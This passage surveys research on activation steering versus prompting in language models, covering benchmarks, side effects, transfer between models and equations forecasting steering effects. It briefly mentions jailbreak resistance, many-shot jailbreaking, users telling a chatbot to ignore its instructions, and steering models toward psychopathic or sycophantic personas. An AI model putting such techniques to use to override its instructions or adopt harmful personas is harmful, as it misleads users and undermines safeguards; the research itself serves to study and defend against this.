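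*Steer Like the LLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on the fact that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. An instruction to be sycophantic, for example, changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. *Steer Like the LLM* therefore lets the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The method learns the list of numbers w and the constant b along with the vector v. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 3αv at the first and nothing at the second. To train it, the researchers run the model with the instruction and record its activations as it gives a successful reply. They then run the model on the same reply without the instruction and adjust v, w and b until the steered activations are close to the recorded ones.

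This method beat prompting on AxBench when applied at every layer, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 in the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 in the larger one. Its higher scores came from expressing the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The improvement may have come from training the vector to imitate the prompt rather than from varying its strength. At a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, a vector trained this way scored 0.903 with a constant strength and 0.900 with a varying one, while a constant-strength vector trained only to make the example answers more likely scored 0.633. In Gemma-2-2B, the simpler training did better, and varying the strength helped. Imitation scored at most 0.367 at a single layer, while the simpler training scored 0.504 with a constant strength and 0.618 with a varying one. Anyone building a vector for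 a new model would still have to try several training methods.

Prompts kept their lead on some other tasks. When Gemma-2-9B had to follow formatting rules, a prompt succeeded 86% of the time and the best method that imitates prompting succeeded 72% of the time. According to the conference's summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, so it can't yet replace the long set of instructions that a company typically gives a chatbot.

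### Broad traits and exact words

The choice of concepts also affects the ranking. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, wrote concepts at three levels of detail, 24 at each level. They scored replies much as AxBench does, but from 0 to 4. The table gives average overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the paper's results for its three subject areas. The averages in the paper's text differ slightly.

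| Level | Example | Prompt | Averaged difference | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | Enthusiasm | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| How to express it | Celebratory emphasis | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | The word "hooray" | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The vectors matched the prompt on broad traits but did far worse on exact wording. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, except that a prompt with three examples beat the vectors on broad traits too.

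Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompts do so well on AxBench, where many of the concepts are narrow. A more formal tone is a broad trait, so a company that wants one could reasonably try a vector. If it needs every email to end with "Yours faithfully", it should use a prompt.

### What stronger control costs

In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, published at the language-processing conference EACL in 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tested steering vectors on a practical writing task. Thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and measured the results mostly with trained classifiers instead of a language-model judge.

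The vectors controlled the first three properties well. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27, and a vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompts and vectors were about equally effective. The researchers tried many strengths for each vector but only one encouraging prompt for each property, so a more forceful prompt might have done better in the small models.

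Above strength 2, the summaries got much worse. They first included made-up facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the target. The made-up facts are more dangerous for a company than the repetition, because they are easy to miss in a fluent summary. Steering towards a sentiment caused more of them than steering towards simpler language. Prompts barely affected quality, and larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries got worse.

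Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining a steering vector with a prompt. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move sentiment by half a point, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. They also tried switching the vector off at tokens where the activation already pointed strongly towards the target, which reduced the damage but weakened control.

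AxBench can miss costs like these because it measures only relevance and fluency besides the concept. Bao and colleagues ran it on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with 100 concepts. They then steered the model towards 50 concepts while it answered short versions of two standard tests, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge:

| Qwen2.5-32B | AxBench score | Mathematics | General knowledge |
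|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 97% | 74% |
| Prompt | 1.060 | 93% | 64% |
| Vector added at every token | 0.982 | 7% | 39% |
| Vector added at four prompt tokens | 1.102 | 79% | 59% |

The vector in the bottom row changes only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It scored highest on AxBench, ahead of prompting, but it lowered the model's mathematics score by 18 points, compared with 4 for the prompt. The vector added at every token scored only a little lower on AxBench but left the model almost unable to do mathematics. The AxBench scores in the first column do not reflect these losses.

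*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on 15 measures, including reasoning, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers varied each method's strength and recorded how side effects grew with control. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, no form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than their prompt without causing more side effects overall. This was also true of the imitating method that beat prompting on AxBench. When they switched the instructions from English to other languages, steering often still worked, but answers became less relevant and less fluent.

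Whether a method has "more side effects overall" depends on how much weight each measure gets. A company that never asks its chatbot to do mathematics might accept a steering vector that Yang and colleagues rank below a prompt.

### What a ranking can settle

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when both papers use AxBench. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, whereas Wu, Arora and colleagues reported about 0.64. The later test used replies half as long, separate instructions for each concept, and different training settings. Methods tested under the same conditions within that paper can still be compared. A simpler adapter scored 0.047 lower than LoRA there (confidence interval 0.021 to 0.072).

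The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave some replies 0 for the concept even though they were plainly about the intended topic, which turns an overall score of 2 into 0. Such mistakes would change the ranking only if the judge made more of them with some methods than with others. If it made them on a tenth of every method's good replies, all the scores would fall by a tenth and the ranking would stay the same. In a small trial with Danish students, they found the students somewhat more generous than the judge, but saw no clear sign that the judge was biased.

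Even a perfect ranking of methods by control wouldn't show which one best explains the model. In *Steer Like the LLM*'s test on the format rules, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed 29% of the rules when the single-layer method was trained to match the prompt's activations and 63% when it was trained only to make the right answers likely. The second version controls the model better, but it wasn't trained to resemble what the model does when it follows an instruction. A researcher studying how models follow instructions might therefore learn more from the first.

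This distinction helps with the dispute over whether prompting is a fair baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions but not to respond to added vectors. They call steering with features "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. Losing to a prompt is weak evidence that a feature doesn't stand for baseball, and control directions and tests of specific predictions are more informative. But a company choosing between methods will use the model as it was trained, so it has no reason to handicap the prompt.

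*On representation steering* argues that researchers should always start with a prompting baseline. Without one, a paper can show that a vector changes behaviour but not that anyone should use it. *On representation steering* also argues that researchers shouldn't prefer vectors just because they need little memory and computation. For a model with seven billion weights and 4,096 tokens of text, a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory the model needs for that text and 0.06% to the computation.

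Benchmarks should also test conditions where prompts are weak. A user can tell a chatbot to ignore its instructions, but can't remove a steering vector that way. When Bao and colleagues added requests that worked against the intended concept, prompting held up worst. The vectors added at every token held up best, but they had also reduced math performance the most. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that vectors trained to suppress a concept withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompts.

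Papers should also report results for the prompt and vector combined. Adding a single-layer vector to the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B's success rate on the format rules from 86% to 93%, with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B, it raised the rate from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell from 82 to 76 out of 100.

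## Tests across different models

A company that has tuned a prompt or a vector on one model will eventually want to use another, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or the supplier has withdrawn the old one. It might hope to keep the artefact itself, such as a particular formal-tone prompt or list of 4,096 numbers. It might hope to keep the method for making it, such as averaging the differences between activations on formal and informal text. Or it might hope to keep a regularity in the results, for example that formality is easier to steer than sycophancy.

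Any of these can transfer without the others. An old vector may do nothing in the new model even when the same recipe quickly produces a good new one. The recipe may work on both models but for different behaviours, so the company has to test each behaviour again. Losing an artefact means some extra work, but losing a regularity is worse for anyone who wants a data sheet, because only regularities allow predictions about a model that nobody has tested.

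### Prompts on models they weren't written for

Chess puzzles make it easy to test whether a prompt carries over from one model to another, because software can check the moves. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six prompt optimisers on eight models. A prompt optimiser is software that tries out new instructions or solved examples, scores the results and keeps the best version. All the models started from the same one-line instruction to find the best move. The optimisers worked on 559 puzzles, and the researchers tested the resulting prompts on 559 others.

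They then tested the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on each of the other seven models. Optimisation hadn't helped the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so they used it only to test prompts from the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from optimisation, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% with the best optimiser, but its prompt lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. This prompt raised accuracy in all seven other models, by between 0.18 percentage points (one puzzle out of 559) and 3.10 points. The largest gain took DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, higher than any optimiser reached by working on DeepSeek directly.

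Without Jev's prompt, the count is 24 gains and 16 losses, a split that chance alone would often produce. Four of the models gained significantly from at least one borrowed prompt, though the researchers didn't adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. A borrowed chess prompt is therefore worth trying, but its chance of helping is not much more than half.

Transfer looks better in Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*. Their prompt contained a solved example, 1,749 characters long, of how to turn programming requests into labelled constraints and logical formulas. Software deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion only if the model's output stayed the same. On average this removed 65% of the characters. The researchers did it separately for six models with 8 to 72 billion weights, then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other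 five models. They repeated the study at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models with usable output | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Average accuracy in those pairs | 78% | 75% |
| Average over all 30 pairs, counting failures as zero | 57% | 70% |
| Pairs that fully matched the original prompt's output | 8 | 7 |

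The shortened prompts usually worked to some extent but seldom perfectly. Longer ones tended to work better on other models. At temperature 0, the software cut the prompt to 63 tokens for Qwen-2.5-32B, and the result worked on no other model. At temperature 0.5, it left 97 tokens for the same model, and the result worked on all five others with an average accuracy of 93%. Shortening a prompt until one model can only just follow it probably removes things that other models need. These results all come from one example and one task.

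In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps and often keep written notes. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, it usually loads the same notes into the new one. The notes they studied contained a role description, some firm principles and a few memories, such as declining a manager's request to skip a verification step. They loaded these notes into three models and ran each model through 96 workplace scenarios, five times each. In most scenarios, somebody presses the agent to break a rule.

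Gemma 4 31B still followed the rules after being challenged in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Gemma's lead was statistically significant over GLM (3.3 points) and barely so over DeepSeek (2.5 points). The 0.7-point gap between DeepSeek and GLM was no larger than the differences between repeat runs of a single model. Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the agent how it would handle such pressure. Every model committed strongly to the rules in every run, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the differences.

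### Why the prompt studies disagree

These studies measure different things. Alfageeh and colleagues check whether a second model reproduces a particular output, Lesort and colleagues check whether the second model's accuracy goes up, and Kang and colleagues mainly check whether two models behave alike when given the same text.

The choice of yardstick can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a prompt raises the share of formal emails from 50% to 80% in one model and from 78% to 80% in another. Both models now write formal emails equally often, so by the last yardstick the prompt has transferred perfectly. But it raised the share by 30 points in the first model and only 2 in the second. Measuring the prompt's effect, rather than the agent's behavior, requires comparing each model with and without the prompt. Kang and colleagues also made this comparison. The notes raised rule-following by 5.8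 points in Gemma and had no clear effect in the other two models. Without the notes, Gemma would have ranked last instead of first.

The kind of information in the prompt probably also matters. A solved example in an unusual notation gives a model information it couldn't have guessed, and any competent model can use that. An optimised chess prompt adds tips and examples that happened to help one model with its own mistakes. The agent's notes were mostly instructions to do what the models already did more than 90% of the time, and they didn't come from any of the three models. Kang and colleagues cite work by Goyal and Ray in which compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, up or down, depending on which model replaced which, while notes with fixed fields transferred reliably.

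Scoring errors can create differences between models, as they can between layouts, but they can't explain all of them. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) used a measure with no right answers. She gave a model two random tokens, appended the most likely next token, and repeated this with the latest two tokens. Some of these runs ended with the model producing one token forever. Placing a fixed text of nine tokens before the two tokens at each step brought the share of such runs close to zero in four models and close to 100% in two. The same text therefore pushed different models in opposite directions, with no scoring software involved. However, the measure is far from ordinary use, and in most of the models the effect it relies on disappears once they can see 16 tokens instead of two.

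### Steering recipes on 36 models

Most papers that introduce a steering method test it on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods more widely. It tested two of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging in size from 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

Those two methods are meant to replace the solved examples in a prompt. One, the function vector, adds the averaged outputs of selected attention heads. For the other, the task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt with five solved examples and record the activation at one layer. They then write it over the activation at that layer while the model processes a new word without examples. If the examples were English-to-Spanish translations and the method works, the model gives the Spanish for "dog" although nothing in the new prompt mentions translation.

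The tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from English. The table gives the share of all combinations of a model and a task in which the vector recovered a given part of the accuracy that five examples produce:

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
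| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The second row is favorable to function vectors because Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, and reported the best result on the same 50 word pairs. Even so, in about a quarter of the combinations, no setting recovered half of the accuracy.

The search also casts doubt on the idea behind function vectors, which is that a few attention heads carry the task. In GPT-J, which the original study examined closely, 2 of the 448 heads were nearly enough for naming capital cities. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for the same task didn't start to work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total.

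The researchers compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, and found no pattern that explained where the methods worked. Models further trained to follow instructions did better with function vectors on average but worse with task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights. Apart from that result for large models, someone with a new model can't tell from its published description whether either method will work.

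### How a missing softmax inflated a result

DoLa, the other method they tested, is supposed to make answers more factual. It changes the model's output probabilities and adds no vector. If we apply the unembedding matrix to an early layer's activation, we get a provisional set of next-token probabilities. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen since then:

F(token) = log [p_last(token) / p_early(token)]

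Chuang and colleagues based DoLa on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token that gains probability there is more likely to be true. They tested it on the Llama 1 family and reported large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

Researchers normally score a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. Converting F to a log probability requires a softmax, which in effect subtracts a number from F at each token. Chuang and colleagues skipped that step and added up the raw values of F. An extra token can't raise an answer's score when the values are log probabilities, which are never above zero, but the raw values were all positive, so each extra token raised the score.

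Here is an invented example, in which the softmax subtracts 2.5 at every token:

| Answer | F per token | Sum without softmax | Sum with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong, 2 tokens | 2 | 4 | 2 × (2 − 2.5) = −1 |
| Long and right, 5 tokens | 1 | 5 | 5 × (1 − 2.5) = −7.5 |

Without the softmax, the right answer wins only because it is longer. Leaving out the softmax was a mistake that helped DoLa on TruthfulQA, where the right answer to a number of questions is the longest one. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this by adding a constant to the model's ordinary token scores and skipping the softmax, which raised TruthfulQA scores without DoLa.

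These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Without DoLa | DoLa as first reported | DoLa with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer scores highest | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Share of probability on correct answers | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Correct answers rank above wrong ones | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The correction removes about half of the gain on the second measure and a third on the last. The remaining gain depends on a cut-off that discards improbable tokens. The corrected figures in the table use a cut-off of zero. With a cut-off of 0.1, Da Silva and colleagues got best scores of 0.25, 0.44 and 0.19, about the same as without DoLa.

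The researchers also ran the corrected version on nine other models, and only Pythia clearly improved on TruthfulQA. Scores for two Llama 3 models, Mistral and OLMo stayed the same. For the largest Qwen 2 model, the share of questions where the correct answer scored highest fell from 0.44 to 0.39. The researchers think the method rarely helped because, in the models they examined, right and wrong answers start to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one does little to separate them.

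The original result therefore came partly from a scoring error and partly from a real gain that doesn't extend to most other models. Repeating the test on only the original model, with the original scoring software, would have revealed neither problem.

### Carrying a vector from one model to another

Two models with activations of the same length can still use their coordinates differently, because nothing in training determines which position is used for what. Suppose a model has an activation of (3, 1) and a token's row in the unembedding matrix is (2, 5). The token's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If we swap the two numbers in both lists, the score is 1 × 5 + 3 × 2, which is still 11. A model with all its lists rearranged this way would write the same text, but a steering vector made for the original would have its numbers in the wrong positions.

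Two models may still share a geometry, with the same words lying close together in both. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the angles between 20,000 tokens in different sizes of the same model. The angles were mostly very similar within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though for some larger Llama models this was true only of the unembedding matrix. They were less similar within Gemma 2.

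If the geometry is similar, a linear map can translate between the two sets of coordinates. Lee and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Choose 100,000 tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Look up each token's row in both unembedding matrices.
3. Find the matrix A that brings the source model's rows as close as possible to the target model's, by minimising the total squared distance.
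4. Multiply the steering vector by A and add the result, at a chosen strength, to the target model's activations.

For example, suppose the vectors for "Dear" and "Hey" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a small model, and (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 0) in a larger one. In the small model, the formality vector (1, −1) is "Dear" minus "Hey". The map turns it into (0, 2, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 2, 1), which raises the score of "Dear" and lowers that of "Hey" in the larger model. The map fits these two tokens exactly, but with 100,000 tokens it can only fit approximately.

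For behaviours such as corrigibility and sycophancy, vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters usually had effects on the 8-billion-parameter model that followed much the same trend as those of its own vectors. Transferred vectors also usually reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models about as well as native ones. The researchers still had to set the strength for each model, using 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest.

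This doesn't show that the map is accurate, because a rough map could also produce a useful vector. Luo and colleagues found that a direction can be far from a steering vector and still have most of its effect, and Lee and colleagues compared the transferred vectors with native ones but not with control directions. The map may also carry over words more than concepts. When Lee and colleagues reversed a vector for preferring immediate rewards, the tokens closest to it included "wait" and "delay", and the transferred version was close to "Wait" and "waiting".

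The method also needs a shared vocabulary, which usually means models from one family. Fitting the map on both models' activations from the same prompts removes this requirement. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) did this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They ran both models in each pair on about a thousand conversations and recorded every layer's activation at the last token.

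The simplest map pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 20 of 32 with layer 10 of 16, and fits a linear regression for each pair. The researchers' own method, MATCHA, builds each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers. The weights depend on the prompt, and a small network then refines the result.

They tested the maps on 300 new prompts, using two measures. The first is how often the mapped activation is closer to the target model's real activation for the same prompt than to its real activation for any other prompt. The second compares the five most likely next tokens under the mapped activation with the five most likely under the real one. It divides the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, so sharing three tokens gives 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and sharing two gives 2/8 = 0.25.

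| Source and target | Right prompt, linear | Right prompt, MATCHA | Token overlap, linear | Token overlap, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 54% | 83% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Larger to smaller | 62% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Smaller to larger | 63% | 81% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Guessing would find the right prompt about once in 300 tries, so even the linear map preserves a lot. But with MATCHA, roughly two of the five most likely tokens are still wrong, and with the linear map closer to three. Differences in model size do surprisingly little harm. Maps involving Gemma were consistently worse. MATCHA's advantage over fixed layer pairs was largest when the models came from different families.

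A linear map is less accurate than MATCHA, but it turns a steering vector into one new vector that works for every input. MATCHA is nonlinear, so Sudakov and colleagues have to map each activation into the other model's coordinates, add the vector there, and map the change back, which introduces errors in both directions. They also fitted and tested the maps only on the last token of a prompt, whereas experimenters often steer at every token of the reply.

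A team that needs only one vector would usually do better to make a new one. AxBench built vectors from 72 examples of each kind, while these maps required about a thousand conversations and access to the internals of both models. A map makes more sense when a team has dozens of vectors to move or no longer has the examples used to make them.

### Do the same things work everywhere?

Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the steerability of 40 datasets in one model and in another, which is still the best direct evidence of a shared regularity. Da Silva and colleagues saw almost no such pattern for function vectors, except that translating from English into another language worked badly in many models. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues used a single recipe on datasets that ranged from easy to nearly impossible to steer, so the datasets had a clear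 order. The word tasks in the function vector study are more alike, and choosing the best of many settings for each task would obscure any order among them.

Broad patterns seem to hold across models better than fine-grained ones. Xu and colleagues found in three models that vectors control broad traits far better than exact wording. Thakur and colleagues found that the kinds of prompt rewrite that did the most damage were largely the same from model to model. But the ranking of individual prompts varies much more. Vera Zúñiga cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which Kendall's W for the agreement between models was only 0.24. Lu and colleagues ranked different orders of the same solved examples by how well they worked, and the rankings for a model with 2.7 billion weights and one with 175 billion had a correlation of just 0.05.

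Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change. For a typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences in one model accounted for 45% of the variation in those effects in the other.

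Part of that gap arises because capable models tend to agree on the right answer, and it disappears when we look only at questions that both models answered correctly. Even so, 45% is low for someone who wants to use one model to learn which sentences of a prompt matter in another. Chlenski and colleagues also measured how deleting a sentence changed the activations of the five models whose activations they could read. Pairs of models shared 84% of the variation in the size of the disturbance, but only 20% of the variation in how closely it lined up with the direction that separates "yes" from "no". A team could therefore use one model to estimate how much an edit will disturb another, but not which way the answer will move.

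## Quantitative models that predict the effect in advance

Several research groups have proposed equations or measurements to predict what a prompt or steering vector will do. Some of the predictions they have tested are much harder than others.

### Fitting is easier than forecasting

Suppose a team measures formality scores of 40, 48, 61 and 66 at steering strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so some cubic will fit any four scores at these strengths exactly. The one that fits these scores predicts 50 at strength 4 and 0 at strength 5, but its perfect fit is no reason to believe either prediction.

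To test an equation properly, the team has to leave some results out of the fitting, forecast them, and compare. The less the new case shares with the old ones, the stricter the test:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Formality at strength 2.5, after tests at 2 and 3 | Inputs, behaviour and model |
| Input | The effect on a complaint that nobody has tested | Behaviour and model |
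| Behaviour | The effect of a politeness vector, after tests of formality | Model |
| Model | The effect of a formality vector in a model released next week | Only the general rule |

The team could estimate the effect at a new strength between 2 and 3 by averaging the results at 2 and 3. An equation is useful only if it predicts better than this average or needs fewer measurements. For a new model, the team has no neighbouring results to average.

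### Prompts and vectors in one equation

Solved examples in a prompt and steering vectors look like very different tools, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in 2025, describe both with one equation. They consider a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its opposite c′. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c once the model has read a prompt x:

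P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which apply before the prompt. The second is the evidence, or how much more probable the prompt is under c than under c′. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changes in the prior and the evidence add.

Examples supply the evidence. Suppose the prompt contains N questions, each already answered as the persona would answer it. If every example counted equally, the log of the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier studies found diminishing returns, with the model's prediction error on the nth example falling roughly as A/n^α. Adding up these terms gives approximately

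A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the returns diminish. It isn't the steering strength, which the paper calls m.

Steering shifts the prior. Bigelow and colleagues assume that one direction in the activations stands for the concept, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to the activation's component along it. Adding m units of that direction then raises the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt. With b for the log prior odds before steering, the whole equation is

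log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where o is the odds. The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), which follows an S-shaped curve. It passes 50% when the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, as an invented example, that b is −4 and the evidence from N examples adds 0.5√N to the log-odds. Without steering, the tipping point is (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to (2/0.5)² = 16.

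| Examples in the prompt | Without steering | With a steering shift of +2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 144 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

The shift in log-odds is the same in every row, but it changes the probability nearly four times as much near a tipping point. A team that tested this vector only on prompts without examples would measure a gain of 10 points and might not expect a gain of 38 elsewhere. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, because a few more examples can suddenly change the model's behaviour.

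### How well the equation forecasts new strengths

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of a set of statements. The researchers combined 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination. They then left out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted a, b, γ and α to the rest, and predicted the missing results.

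The correlation between forecasts and measurements averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the tipping points alone, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively. It was also 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

Four fitted numbers are very few for 725 averages, so this is much better evidence than the cubic's perfect fit. But effects at new strengths are the easiest kind to forecast. Between −1 and 1, the tested strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the missing results there had close neighbours, and the researchers report no comparison with averaging those neighbours. Correlation also doesn't detect constant errors, so forecasts that were all 10 points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

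A harder test on the same data would be to fit the equation only to the 53 of 725 results with no examples or no steering, then forecast the other 672, where examples and steering act together. This would directly test the claim that the two effects add. Even success wouldn't show that the language model applies Bayes' rule, because the equation has the same form as an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α).

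The equation also holds only for moderate strengths, up to about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even after many examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives what happens to next-token probabilities as the strength grows without bound. Layer normalisation may explain why they approach a limit. It rescales the activation, so when the added vector is large enough, the output depends almost entirely on that vector rather than the prompt. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the test questions and "no" to the other half, so a model that ignored the question would match the persona 50% of the time, which would explain the drift.

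The most important limit for a data sheet is that the researchers refitted all four numbers for every combination of persona and model. For a new persona, the equation gives the curve's general shape, but the team has to measure its position. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Most of the tests also used yes-or-no answers. The exception was a task with three sentiment labels, in which the examples swapped the labels' meanings. The correlation there was 0.96, but the model still had to choose between only two rules, the normal labels and the swapped ones.

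### Forecasts for new inputs

With two possible answers, the log-odds equal the gap between the answers' scores. The number a is therefore an average version of steerability, which Tan and colleagues found to vary widely between questions. Because Bigelow and colleagues fit one value of a to averages over many prompts, their equation can forecast how often the model will answer like the persona, but not which questions steering will push away from the persona's answer.

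Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, offer a guarantee about groups of inputs that doesn't depend on any equation for the model. They draw prompts at random and record which results come up. Suppose a formality score falls into one of B bins. If a bin comes up with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most B(1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, the team needs

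n ≥ log(δ/B) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, the team needs 104 draws to be 95% confident that it has seen every bin that comes up at least 5% of the time.

This works for any model, but only for the distribution of prompts that the team sampled. An attacker could still find a rare prompt that reaches a bin that never appeared in the sample. Cheng and colleagues call a model controllable over a set of results if users can reach all of them from every starting prompt. They found that language and image models seldom met this standard, even on simple tasks, and that controllability depended heavily on the model and the task.

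Other work studies how long a prompt must be to produce a desired output. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes k–ε controllability. A model has this property if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but a fraction ε of the desired outputs. The paper also presents a theorem about attention. Roughly, prompts of at most k tokens can't produce an output if the existing text pulls away from it by more than k times a constant. If the pull is 50 and the constant is 2, no added prompt shorter than 25 tokens can work, and 25 tokens may not be enough.

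*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reviews earlier formal results on steering vectors and notes that they depend on strong assumptions or on treating the model as approximately linear. Its own method, borrowed from engineering, uses feedback, as a thermostat does, to correct errors that can't be predicted exactly.

### Why some behaviours have no good vector

Braun and colleagues tested whether they could predict how well a vector would work from the pairs of answers used to build it. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues' study, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the analysis.

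The first predictor is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference, h⁺ − h⁻. The second is how well the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ⁺² + σ⁻²)/2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two groups' average positions along the vector, and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are their standard deviations. Across the 36 datasets, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. In the six most steerable datasets, between 10% and 23% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts. In the six least steerable, around half were.

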